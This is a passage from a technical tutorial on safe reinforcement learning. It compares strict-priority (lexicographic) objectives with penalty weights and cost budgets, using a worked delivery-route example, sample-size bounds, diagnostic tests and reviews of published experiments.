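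The algorithm needs the number of options that tie on each objective as an input, so that it can tell when to move on. Without that number, it would keep trying to separate Routes 1 and 2, which tie, indefinitely. Xue and colleagues argue that this requirement is no stronger than the usual assumption for a single objective, that the best option is unique. It is still demanding for a safety designer, because knowing that exactly two routes tie for the lowest cost is not much easier than knowing the gap to the third.

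The number of trials grows as one over the square of the gap. With four routes and a 5 per cent chance of error, their formula guarantees that the agent discards Route 3 after about 1.5 million trips per route. That is far more than the 1,000 trips in the table, partly because the formula allows for noise with a standard deviation of about 1, while a single trip's violation count on Route 2 has a standard deviation of only 0.14.

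Their second algorithm uses all the objectives in every round. Its guarantee includes a number λ that limits how much any option can gain on a lower objective per unit lost on a higher one. With one cost and one reward, λ is the same as the steepest slope K, so a finite exchange rate is useful even in an algorithm designed for strict ordering.

### Budgets at and near the minimum

With a budget, the agent compares each cost estimate with a fixed limit. At d = C_min = 0.02, Route 2's true cost is exactly on the limit, so its estimate exceeds the limit about half the time and the agent rejects the best route. About a quarter of the time, the agent rejects Route 2 but accepts Route 1, and loses 3 units of reward. In another quarter of cases, it rejects both and concludes that no route meets the budget.

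A budget of 0.03 works much better if the agent has to commit to one route. Route 2's estimate exceeds 0.03 only if it is more than 2.26 standard errors too high, which has a probability of 1.2 per cent. Route 3's estimate falls below 0.03 only if it is more than 2.90 standard errors too low, which has a probability of 0.2 per cent. With the same data and a penalty weight of 225, which is close to the best compromise, the corresponding mistakes have probabilities of 1.7 and 2.1 per cent. The budget does better because each comparison involves only one noisy estimate, but the designer has to know roughly where C_min lies to place the limit between the two costs.

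Hüyük and Tekin (2019), in *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, prove that if the learner knows the best attainable value of each objective, or a value close to it, the expected loss from choosing wrong options stays below a fixed limit however many rounds are played. For a learner without that knowledge, they prove only that the loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

An agent that can mix routes loses most of the advantage of the larger budget. With exact costs and a budget of 0.03, it takes Route 3 on a third of trips and Route 2 on the rest. With estimated costs, it picks the mixture whose estimated cost is 0.03, so the true cost exceeds 0.03 about half the time. For example, if Route 2's estimate is one standard error too low, the agent takes Route 3 on 42 per cent of trips, and the true cost is 0.0326.

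The remedy is to train with a tighter budget than the real one. With a training budget of 0.0225, the chance that the true cost exceeds the real budget of 0.03 drops from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. This margin of 0.0075 reduces reward by 0.75, because the multiplier λ* is 100 and measures the reward lost per unit of budget removed. At d = C_min no margin is possible, because no policy can meet a tighter budget.

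### Estimates that are too low

The noise considered so far is equally likely to raise or lower an estimate, but the lowest of several estimates is biased downward because noise has probably lowered it. The lower of the estimates for Routes 1 and 2 is 0.0175 on average, although both true costs are 0.02. With 100 routes that all cost 0.02, the lowest estimate would average about 0.009. If a designer used that value as C₁ in the two-stage procedure and added a slack of 0.01, the budget would be about 0.019, still below the true minimum of 0.02. Re-estimating the chosen policy's cost on fresh trips removes this bias.

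Cost estimates can also be too low for routes that the agent has rarely tried. After 50 trips on Route 3, there is an 8 per cent chance that the agent has seen no violations and so estimates the cost at zero. Neural networks that predict costs can make similar errors. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) names underestimated cost as the primary reason that constrained methods break their limits during training. Its method records high-cost regions and adds an extra cost that steers the agent away from them.

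*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains why such errors matter more for a cost limit than for a reward. An inaccurate reward estimate can still improve the policy if it ranks the actions correctly. But even a small error in a cost estimate can disrupt the multiplier and policy updates, because the multiplier depends on the difference between the estimate and the budget. If the estimate is too low, training pushes the policy past the true limit.

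That work replaces the estimated cost with an upper confidence bound, a value that the true cost probably doesn't exceed. After 50 trips without a violation, a 95 per cent upper bound is about 0.06 instead of zero, so the agent would no longer treat Route 3 as harmless. However, the bound can make the agent too cautious. With 1,000 trips on Route 2, adding two standard errors raises a typical estimate from 0.02 to 0.029, and a budget of 0.025 would then exclude the best route. More trips reduce this problem by bringing the bound closer to the estimate.

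### Errors in the monitor

Recording more trips does not correct the error from a monitor that misses violations. Suppose the monitor misses 40 per cent of violations on every route. The recorded costs of Routes 1 to 4 are then 0.012, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.12.

- A budget of 0.05 on recorded cost allows a true cost of 0.05/0.6 = 0.083. An agent that can mix routes uses the difference by taking Route 4 on two trips in nine and Route 3 otherwise.
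- A weight of 150 acts as a weight of 90, which is below the threshold of 100. Route 3 then scores 6.5 and Route 2 scores 6.2, so the agent takes Route 3. The weight would have to exceed 167 to be exact.
- A strict ordering with no slack still leads to Route 2, because multiplying every cost by 0.6 doesn't change their order.

A strict ordering with slack is less robust, because a slack of 0.02 on recorded cost allows a true difference of 0.033, which is enough to admit Route 3. If the designer knows the miss rate, they can correct all these errors by dividing the recorded costs by 0.6.

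False alarms mainly affect budgets. If the monitor reports a violation on 4 per cent of the trips that have none, every recorded cost rises by nearly 0.04. Route 2's cost becomes 0.059, and no route meets a budget of 0.05. The differences in cost between routes shrink by only 4 per cent, so the strict order stays the same and a weight of 150 has the effect of a weight of 144.

Strict ordering also fails if the miss rate varies between routes. Suppose the monitor misses 70 per cent of violations on Route 3, which runs through a tunnel, and catches every violation on the other routes. Route 3 has a recorded cost of 0.015, lower than Route 2's 0.02, and earns more than Route 2, so every method that relies on these records favours Route 3. Raising the penalty weight strengthens that preference, and a budget of 0.02 does not rule out Route 3.

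Collecting more data makes this mistake more likely. With 1,000 trips per route, a strict ordering ranks Route 3 above Route 2 about 80 per cent of the time, because noise sometimes hides the false advantage. With 10,000 trips, it does so more than 99 per cent of the time. An agent that searches a large set of policies is also likely to find those whose violations the monitor misses, since they have the lowest recorded costs.

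Smaller differences in the miss rate matter too. If the monitor misses half the violations on Route 3, the recorded gap between Routes 2 and 3 falls from 0.03 to 0.005, and the exact weight rises from 100 to 600. A strict ordering without slack still chooses correctly if there are enough trips, but a slack of 0.015 now admits Route 3. The designer therefore needs to know how the miss rate varies between situations, as well as its average. One way to estimate this is to have people review a sample of trips from each route.

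Errors can also persist when a rule depends on earlier events. Suppose a vehicle may enter a yard only after a guard has opened the gate. If the detector misses the opening, the monitor will count a permitted entry as a violation, and if the detector reports an opening that never happened, the monitor will miss a real violation. One bad reading can affect every later record until the gate's status is reset.

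Researchers have studied this problem for reward machines, small state machines that track an agent's progress through a task. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that most methods for learning these machines assume that events are detected perfectly, and that detection errors lead to incorrect machines. Their method uses sensor readings to assign a probability to each possible state of the machine. In their tests, it performed about as well as methods that used handcrafted machines.

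*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) compares ways of using an imperfect detector. One treats an event as certain once its probability passes a threshold, and another updates the probabilities as if readings at different times were independent. Both worked well with a perfect detector, but each was sensitive to errors in at least one test. A method that accounted for how events depend on each other over time was much more robust. These experiments concern task rewards, but the same problem arises for a safety monitor with a faulty camera, since readings that share a fault should not be counted as independent evidence.

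### Why a noisy multiplier drifts upward

An adaptive multiplier adds up every difference between estimated cost and budget, including the noise. When d = C_min, the noise makes the multiplier rise without limit. Suppose the delivery agent has a budget of 0.02 and always takes Route 2. After each round of 1,000 trips, the algorithm changes λ by 2,000 times the estimated overrun. The true overrun is zero, so noise alone moves λ up or down by about 9 per round.

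Such a sequence is called a random walk. Its average would stay the same if λ could move freely in both directions, but the update rule keeps λ from going below zero, and in this example λ rarely gets that low. Once λ falls below 100, the agent switches to Route 3, whose cost exceeds the budget, and λ rises by up to 60 per round. No policy has a true cost below the budget, so nothing similar brings λ back down when it is high. λ therefore has a lower limit near 100 but no upper limit, and its average distance above the lower limit grows as the square root of the number of rounds. Starting from 100, λ averages about 170 after 100 rounds and 810 after 10,000.

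This drift is a problem even though any weight above 100 is exact, because raising the weight has the same effect as shrinking the slack. At λ = 810, the slack between Routes 1 and 2 is 0.0037, and an agent that compares them on 1,000 trips each prefers Route 1 about 28 per cent of the time. If training continues long enough, the multiplier ends up imposing a strict ordering with no slack, in which noise determines the choice between tied options.

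Adding a slack τ to the budget supplies the missing downward pull, and the average height of λ above its floor then settles at roughly

η·s² / (2τ)

where η is the multiplier's step size and s is the standard error of the cost estimate in each round. In the example, a slack of 0.001 keeps λ about 20 above the floor on average, and a slack of 0.0001 keeps it about 200 above. Larger batches help as well, because they reduce s.

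Reducing the step size over time also limits the drift. In their policy-gradient algorithm, Skalse and colleagues require the squares of the multiplier's step sizes to have a finite sum, which keeps the accumulated noise finite. With a step size of 2,000/t in round t, the standard deviation of the accumulated noise never exceeds about 11. But smaller steps make the multiplier slower to reach a high threshold. If the rewards were ten times as large, λ would have to reach 1,000. If the agent stayed on Route 3 until then, this would take 17 rounds with a constant step size and about 10 million with the shrinking one.

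A third remedy is to cap λ, which again requires some knowledge of the problem. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves a useful bound on violations only if the cap times the Slater margin ζ is at least 1, with rewards scaled to a range of 1. For the delivery agent, the cap must therefore be at least 9/ζ, which is also the general bound on λ*. No finite cap meets this condition at d = C_min, where ζ = 0. A higher cap reduces the part of the violation bound that comes from errors in the reward estimate, but not the part that comes from errors in the cost estimate.

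### Sample sizes for small and zero violations

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) work out how many samples a learner needs to meet a budget. The learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. They compare two goals, both of which require the final policy to earn within ε of the best reward. Relaxed feasibility allows the policy to exceed the budget by up to ε, while strict feasibility does not allow it to exceed the budget at all.

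Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from the samples, then uses an adaptive multiplier and returns an equal mixture of all the policies it found. It loosens the budget slightly for relaxed feasibility and tightens the budget for strict feasibility.

Relaxed feasibility takes no more samples than an MDP without constraints, apart from logarithmic factors. Strict feasibility takes more by a factor that grows as 1/ζ², because it requires a safety margin. If the cost estimates may be wrong by e, the learner has to tighten the budget by about e, which reduces the reward by about λ*·e. In the worst case λ* is proportional to 1/ζ, so e has to be proportional to ε·ζ to keep the loss below ε. The number of samples grows as 1/e², and therefore as 1/(ε²·ζ²).

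Vaswani and colleagues illustrate this with two options. One earns a large reward but exceeds the budget by ζ, and the other earns nothing but costs ζ less than the budget. The best policy chooses each half the time. If the reward is 100, that policy earns 50. Now suppose the learner overestimates the safer option's cost by 0.01. If ζ is 0.1, the learner must choose the safer option 53 per cent of the time and earns 47.4. If ζ is 0.01, the safer option's estimated cost equals the budget, so the learner always chooses it and earns nothing.

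They also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the factor of 1/ζ² on every problem. Later work finds the same factor in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) drops the simulator, so the agent has to collect its data by acting. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) allows k constraints. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) covers large problems described by n numerical features. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) considers long-run averages per step instead of discounted totals.

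The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of an episode or 1/(1 − γ), and M measures how long the effects of the starting state last.

| Setting | Samples needed, allowing violations up to ε | Extra factor for zero violation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, discounted | S·A·H³/ε² | H²/ζ² |
| Learning by acting (episodes) | S·A·H³/ε² | H²/ζ² |
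| k constraints | k·S·A·H³/ε² | k²·H²/ζ² |
| n features | n²·H⁴/ε² | H²/ζ² |
| Long-run average | S·A·M/ε² | 1/ζ² |

The extra factor in the last row has no H because ζ is an average per step there, while in the other rows it is a total over about H steps. So with a single constraint, the extra factor is always 1/m², where m is the margin as a fraction of the largest possible cost. A margin of 1 per cent multiplies the number of samples by 10,000. Wei and colleagues prove that the factor is unavoidable in their setting too. For problems with features, the dependence on ζ is only conjectured to be the best possible.

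Some algorithms are designed to avoid any violation during learning as well as at the end. According to *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), this may be impossible to guarantee with high probability unless the learner starts with a policy known to be strictly within the budget. No such policy exists when d = C_min.

As ζ approaches zero, the number of samples needed for strict feasibility grows without limit. The delivery example shows why no algorithm can avoid this at d = C_min without further knowledge. If Routes 1 and 2 both cost 0.02, an agent that must earn within 1 of R_L has to take Route 2 most of the time. If Route 1 costs 0.0199, an agent that must attain the minimum cost can never take Route 2. To meet both requirements, the agent has to find out which case holds. Detecting a difference of 0.0001 at two standard errors takes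 about 16 million trips on each route, and the true difference could be even smaller.

Knowing the minimum gap between unequal costs removes the difficulty. If a designer knows that the costs of any two routes are either equal or at least 0.03 apart, a strict ordering with a slack of 0.015 needs only enough trips to distinguish a difference of 0 from one of 0.03. The number of trips then depends on the gap, not on ζ.

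A designer without that knowledge can still aim for an excess cost of at most ε. The relaxed bound of Wei and colleagues requires only that some policy meets the budget, so it holds even at d = C_min, because loosening the budget creates the margin that the proof needs. The designer also has to estimate C_min, and any error in that estimate adds to the excess. For the delivery agent, measuring the difference between Routes 1 and 2 to within 0.01 instead of 0.0001 reduces the number of trips needed per route from 16 million to about 1,600.

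## Testing a trained agent for strict priority

A designer can test for strict priority by training a few more policies and comparing their costs and rewards with the agent's. Four tests cover the main ways a penalty or budget can fail, and none requires knowing K or C_min in advance.

### Compare the agent with a cost-only policy

For the first test, the designer trains another agent to minimise cost alone and measures both agents on fresh trips. Under strict priority, the two costs match. If the original agent has the higher cost, it has traded safety for reward, which suggests that the penalty weight was below the exact weight or the budget was above C_min. The size of the excess helps distinguish the two causes. An agent that can mix routes usually uses up its budget, so a budget of 0.035 gives a cost of 0.035. With a penalty, the optimum is normally a single route, and a weight of 90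 gives Route 3's cost of 0.05.

If the cost-only policy has the higher cost, its training has failed, and the designer has to improve it before drawing any conclusion. The failure is harder to notice when both agents are equally unsafe. In Intersection, a simulated road junction with dense traffic, every algorithm Skalse and colleagues tried had about the same collision cost as a random agent. A cost-only agent trained by the same methods would probably have done no better, so the other agents would have passed this test. Adding a random policy and a hand-built controller to the comparison helps the designer catch such cases.

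### Multiply the rewards by 10

For the second test, the designer multiplies every task reward by 10, changes nothing else and retrains. The lexicographic optimum stays the same, because the costs have not changed and neither has the order of the rewards. A penalty's optimum may move, since

10·R − 200·C = 10·(R − 20·C)

and a weight of 200 now acts as a weight of 20. Routes 3 and 4 tie at 100 and Route 2 scores only 76, so the delivery agent abandons Route 2.

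A weight of 2,000 passes the test, because a tenth of it is still above the threshold of 100. An agent with a fixed budget of any size also passes, because the constraint doesn't depend on reward. The test therefore detects penalties with too small a margin, but it can't distinguish a loose budget from strict priority, which the cost-only comparison can do.

Training can cause a false pass or a false failure. Some software normalises rewards before subtracting the penalty, which undoes the rescaling and produces a false pass. An adaptive multiplier is likely to produce a false failure, because λ* also rises tenfold and λ may not reach it before training ends. For a fixed penalty, the designer can add a control run that multiplies the rewards, the penalty weight and any entropy bonus by 10. This leaves the original optimum unchanged, so any change in behaviour comes from the optimiser.

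### Double the weight

The third test is to double the weight and see whether the cost falls. In theory it can't rise. Suppose the optimum is π₁ at a weight of w₁ and π₂ at a larger weight of w₂. Each policy scores at least as well as the other at its own weight:

R(π₁) − w₁·C(π₁) ≥ R(π₂) − w₁·C(π₂)

R(π₂) − w₂·C(π₂) ≥ R(π₁) − w₂·C(π₁)

Adding these inequalities cancels the rewards and leaves (w₂ − w₁)·(C(π₁) − C(π₂)) ≥ 0, so π₂'s safety cost is no higher than π₁'s. A clear rise in safety cost from π₁ to π₂ therefore means training has failed.

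If the cost falls, the original weight was not exact. For example, doubling a weight of 90 moves the delivery agent from Route 3 to Route 2. If the cost stays the same, the weight may still be too small. Doubling the agent's weight from 30 to 60 leaves the cost unchanged, though both weights are too small. This test is therefore convincing only together with the first test.

As the penalty weight is repeatedly doubled, the cost in a finite MDP drops in jumps and then stops falling. For the vehicle whose cost is half the square of its speed, each doubling cuts the excess cost to a quarter, but never to zero. If the excess keeps shrinking like this, no finite weight is exact, and a budget with a small slack is a better choice.

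For an agent with a budget, the corresponding test is to lower the budget. If the safety cost falls with it, the agent was using the extra budget to earn reward. The table shows the expected results of the first three tests for the delivery agent, assuming perfect training.

| Test | Weight 90 | Weight 200 | Weight 2,000 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost above the cost-only policy's | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
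| Rewards multiplied by 10 | Route 3 to Route 4 | Route 2 to Route 3 or 4 | no change | no change |
| Weight doubled or budget halved | cost falls to 0.02 | no change | no change | cost falls to 0.025 |

The results for a weight of 2,000 are the same as those for strict priority.

### Look for reward lost without any gain in safety

An agent that always takes Route 1 can pass all three tests, even though it earns a reward of 5 and could earn 8 at the same cost. To catch this, the designer looks for a policy with the same cost and a higher reward among those from the other tests and any saved during training. If there is none, the designer can hold the agent's cost at its measured level and continue training on reward. A substantial gain means that the agent could have earned more reward at the same cost.

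This failure suggests that the weight is so large that noise or rounding hides differences in reward, that the strict ordering allows no slack, or that the agent stopped attempting its task before learning it. The cost-only policies are a useful baseline because they choose among the safest routes at random. An agent whose average reward is no higher than theirs has learned nothing from its reward.

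### How many trials the tests need

If an agent completes n independent trials without a violation, its violation rate could still be above zero. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the rate p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. No violations in 300 trials gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent, and none in 3,000 gives about 0.1 per cent. One violation in 3,000 trials raises the bound to 0.16 per cent, and bringing it back to 0.1 per cent takes about 4,700 trials in total, with no further violations.

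The rule depends on several conditions:

- The trials have to be independent. Steps within a trip are not, so the designer should count trips.
- The monitor has to catch every violation. If it misses 40 per cent of them, a clean record in 3,000 trials supports a bound of only 0.17 per cent.
- The designer can't pick the agent for its clean record. Suppose 20 saved versions of an agent all have a true rate of 0.1 per cent. With 3,000 trials each, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them has no violations. The chosen version needs a new set of trials.
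- The trials have to include the dangerous situations. At the level crossing that the agent reaches on one trip in 10,000, 3,000 ordinary trips have only a 26 per cent chance of testing it at all. Starting 3,000 clean trials at the crossing bounds the violation rate there at 0.1 per cent, and so its contribution to an average trip at one in 10 million.

Comparing two rare rates takes far more trials than bounding one. If the agent and the cost-only policy both complete 3,000 trials without a violation, each rate is probably below 0.1 per cent, but one could still be many times the other. Suppose the true rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. In 3,000 trials of each policy, the less safe one averages 3 violations and the safer one 1.5, and about a third of the time the less safe policy has no more violations than the safer one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5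 per cent level, the designer needs about 37,000 trials of each policy. With rates of 0.1 and 0.09 per cent, the number rises to about 1.2 million, because it grows with the inverse square of the difference. By the same standard, 460 trips on each route are enough to distinguish Route 3 from Route 2.

No number of trials can prove that two costs are equal, so the result of the first test should be an upper bound on the excess. If both agents take Route 2 and each makes 10,000 trips, the bound is about 0.003 above the observed difference. Reducing that margin to 0.001 takes about 106,000 trips each. In a simulator, running both agents from the same starting conditions with the same random events can reduce the number of trips needed.

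### Lexicographic learners against constrained learners

Skalse and colleagues compared their lexicographic algorithms with three constrained ones in three simulated environments, with ten runs of each algorithm. RCPO uses a multiplier to keep the expected cost within a limit. AproPO is designed to keep both reward and cost within chosen ranges, and VaR_AC is designed to keep the cost below a limit on at least 95 per cent of runs. All three had a cost limit of 10 in the first environment, 5 in the second and 1 in the third, while the lexicographic algorithms had no limit.

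CartSafe, the first environment, is the most informative about strict priority. The agent balances a pole on a moving cart, earns more the higher the pole is, and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. All the algorithms except VaR_AC learned fairly safe behaviour. Of these, the lexicographic version of deep Q-learning earned the most reward, followed by RCPO and AproPO. The two lexicographic policy-gradient algorithms had lower costs and earned the least.

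Skalse and colleagues note that an agent in CartSafe can earn a high reward without leaving the safe region. By that standard, none of their algorithms found the lexicographic optimum. In their plots of the learned policies, the Q-learning agent sometimes leaves the region, so it fails the first test. The policy-gradient agents stay inside but earn little reward, so they fail the fourth. In a separate comparison of the two policy-gradient algorithms, costs were similar but one earned more reward.

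In GridNav, the grid with scattered unsafe squares, the lexicographic Q-learning agent that earned nothing mostly stayed near its starting square. In Intersection, where no algorithm beat random behaviour on cost, a lexicographic agent and RCPO earned the most reward. Skalse and colleagues regard the lexicographic agent's result as failing gracefully, because the agent still pursues its second objective when the first is too difficult. A designer who wants strict priority may prefer the agent to stop in that case.

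The paper presents these results as curves and descriptions, without a table of costs and rewards. It tested RCPO with only one cost limit per environment. In CartSafe that limit was 10, well above the attainable minimum of zero, so RCPO could incur a cost of 10 and still solve its own problem correctly. None of the three competing methods used a fixed penalty, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether a well-chosen penalty weight would have done as well.

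### Prioritised soft Q-decomposition

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, present a method (PSQD) for agents with continuous actions, such as robot arms. The agent first learns the safety task and estimates the value Q₁ of every action for that task. An action is permitted if its value is within ε of the best in the current state. To the value of each action for the second task, PSQD then adds

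ln(1) = 0 if the action is permitted, and ln(0) = −∞ if it is not

This applies an infinite penalty to forbidden actions instead of to cost. The agent never chooses a forbidden action, and it chooses each permitted action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that action's value for the second task. In practice, it samples actions from the policies it has already learned and rejects the forbidden ones.

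In the main comparison, the agent had to reach the top of a flat area without hitting an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. Rietz and colleagues trained PSQD and several baselines first to avoid the obstacle, then to reach the goal. Only PSQD continued to avoid every collision. Some baselines did better on the second task because they reached the goal sooner by driving through the obstacle. Rietz and colleagues again report the results as curves.

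The baselines were weak substitutes for a tuned penalty. Two were versions of the standard algorithms SAC and PPO, with an added term that kept the new policy close to the obstacle-avoiding one. That term discourages harmless changes as well as dangerous ones. Two others combined the values of the two tasks without a priority rule. The closest to an ordinary penalty was a version of PSQD that subtracted 100 from the reward for each forbidden action. Rietz and colleagues tried no other penalty size. Each step outside the goal area reduced the reward by 5, so a forbidden action was as bad as 20 extra steps. The area was 20 units wide and each step was one unit long, so going round the obstacle probably took fewer than 20 extra steps. The penalty may therefore have been large enough in theory, and the collisions may have been due to imperfect training.

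A second experiment used a simulated robot arm with nine controls, which had to reach a target without entering a forbidden block. PSQD went round the block, while a baseline that added the values of the two tasks went through it. The baseline was likely to do this because the bonus for reaching the target was 100 and the penalty for each step inside the block was 10. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that the method behind this baseline was never meant to enforce priorities.

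They also varied ε in the obstacle task, with five random seeds for each value:

| Slack ε | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1 or 0.25 | optimal | no improvement |
| 0.63 or 1.58 | near-optimal | much better |
| 3.98, 10 or 100 | collisions | optimal |

PSQD thus requires choosing a slack, ε, instead of a weight, and the good values here span less than a factor of 16. Rietz and colleagues suggest inspecting the learned action values in important states and setting ε to rule out the unwanted actions.

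They describe lexicographic tasks as insensitive to the scale of rewards, but this is only partly true of PSQD. Multiplying the second task's rewards by 10 never admits a forbidden action, though it makes the choice among permitted actions less random. Multiplying the safety cost by 10 has much the same effect as dividing ε by 10. A slack of 1.58 would then act like one of about 0.16, and in that range the agent makes no progress towards the goal.

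PSQD can also combine policies without further training. In the obstacle task, the combined agent never collided but sometimes got stuck inside the U, so it would have passed the first test and failed the fourth. After further training on recorded data alone, its reward matched that of a path-planning program.

### LexiSafe against offline baselines

Yang and colleagues tested LexiSafe on 12 tasks with recorded data, five from Safety-Gymnasium and seven from a similar collection called Bullet Safety Gym. They trained five agents per task with different random seeds and evaluated them on 250 runs in total. They divided each cost by the task's budget and counted an agent as safe whenever the result was below 1. The averages here are calculated from their results for individual tasks.

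| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.69 | 0.56 | 12 |
| LSPC-O | 0.63 | 0.20 | 12 |
| BC-Safe | 0.61 | 0.70 | 9 |
| COptiDICE | 0.52 | 2.45 | 4 |
| FISOR | 0.42 | 0.06 | 12 |
| CPQ | 0.16 | 0.93 | 7 |

LexiSafe had the highest average reward and stayed within budget on every task, which supports the claim that it handles a budget well. Under strict priority, however, FISOR ranks above LexiSafe. FISOR imposes hard safety constraints, and on all 12 tasks it had both a lower cost and a lower reward than LexiSafe. Yang and colleagues call FISOR overly conservative, but a designer who wanted the lowest possible cost would choose it.

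On some tasks, LexiSafe had a higher safety cost than LSPC-O, which uses separate models for safety and reward, without earning more reward. On HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot has to run within a speed limit, both earned 0.97, but LexiSafe's cost was 0.69 and LSPC-O's was 0.10. On CarCircle, LexiSafe earned 0.71 at a cost of 0.58, while LSPC-O earned 0.72 at a cost of 0.04. LexiSafe fails the first test on both tasks, and loosening the budget can't justify these failures because the higher cost brought no higher reward. Yang and colleagues tuned LexiSafe's settings by hand, which may also have given it some advantage in reward.

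LexiSafe compares its version for several ranked costs with a weighted penalty in a driving simulator. The penalty used a weight of 1 on speeding and 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 on crashes. The ranked version met its limits on both costs and kept a high reward. The penalty agents were less safe throughout, and raising the crash weight did not reliably reduce crashes.

With perfect optimisation, a heavier crash weight can't increase the crash cost, and a large enough one should bring it close to the minimum. LexiSafe reached a lower crash cost from the same data, so the problem was probably in training with heavy weights on recorded data rather than in the penalty's optimum. The sweep was also incomplete because it fixed the speeding weight at 1, and no crash weight could then make speeding outrank reward.

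### Comparing methods that have different goals

These experiments can't show whether lexicographic methods are better than penalties or budgets at reaching the same goal, because the methods were given different goals. Route 3, for example, is a perfect result with a budget of 0.05 but a failure with a budget of 0.02, whichever algorithm found it. The lexicographic learners' goals also differed, since each had its own slack, and a larger slack would have moved them towards the budget methods.

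Differences between implementations add to the uncertainty. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, ran several versions of the same algorithms with a cost limit of 25. On PointGoal1, three versions of TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier all met the limit, but their rewards were 0.72, 0.65 and 0.33 on a scale where unconstrained PPO earns 1. One version of PPO with a multiplier exceeded the limit by 50 per cent, while another stayed 23 per cent below it. A lexicographic method could therefore win or lose a comparison depending on which version of a baseline the experimenters used.

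A fairer experiment would start with a small finite environment such as GridNav, where linear programming can find C_min and R_L exactly. The experimenters could then set the budget method's limit to C_min + τ, give the lexicographic method the same total slack, and increase the penalty weight until it exceeded K. If they spent equal effort tuning each method, the remaining differences in excess cost and lost reward would come from the algorithms.
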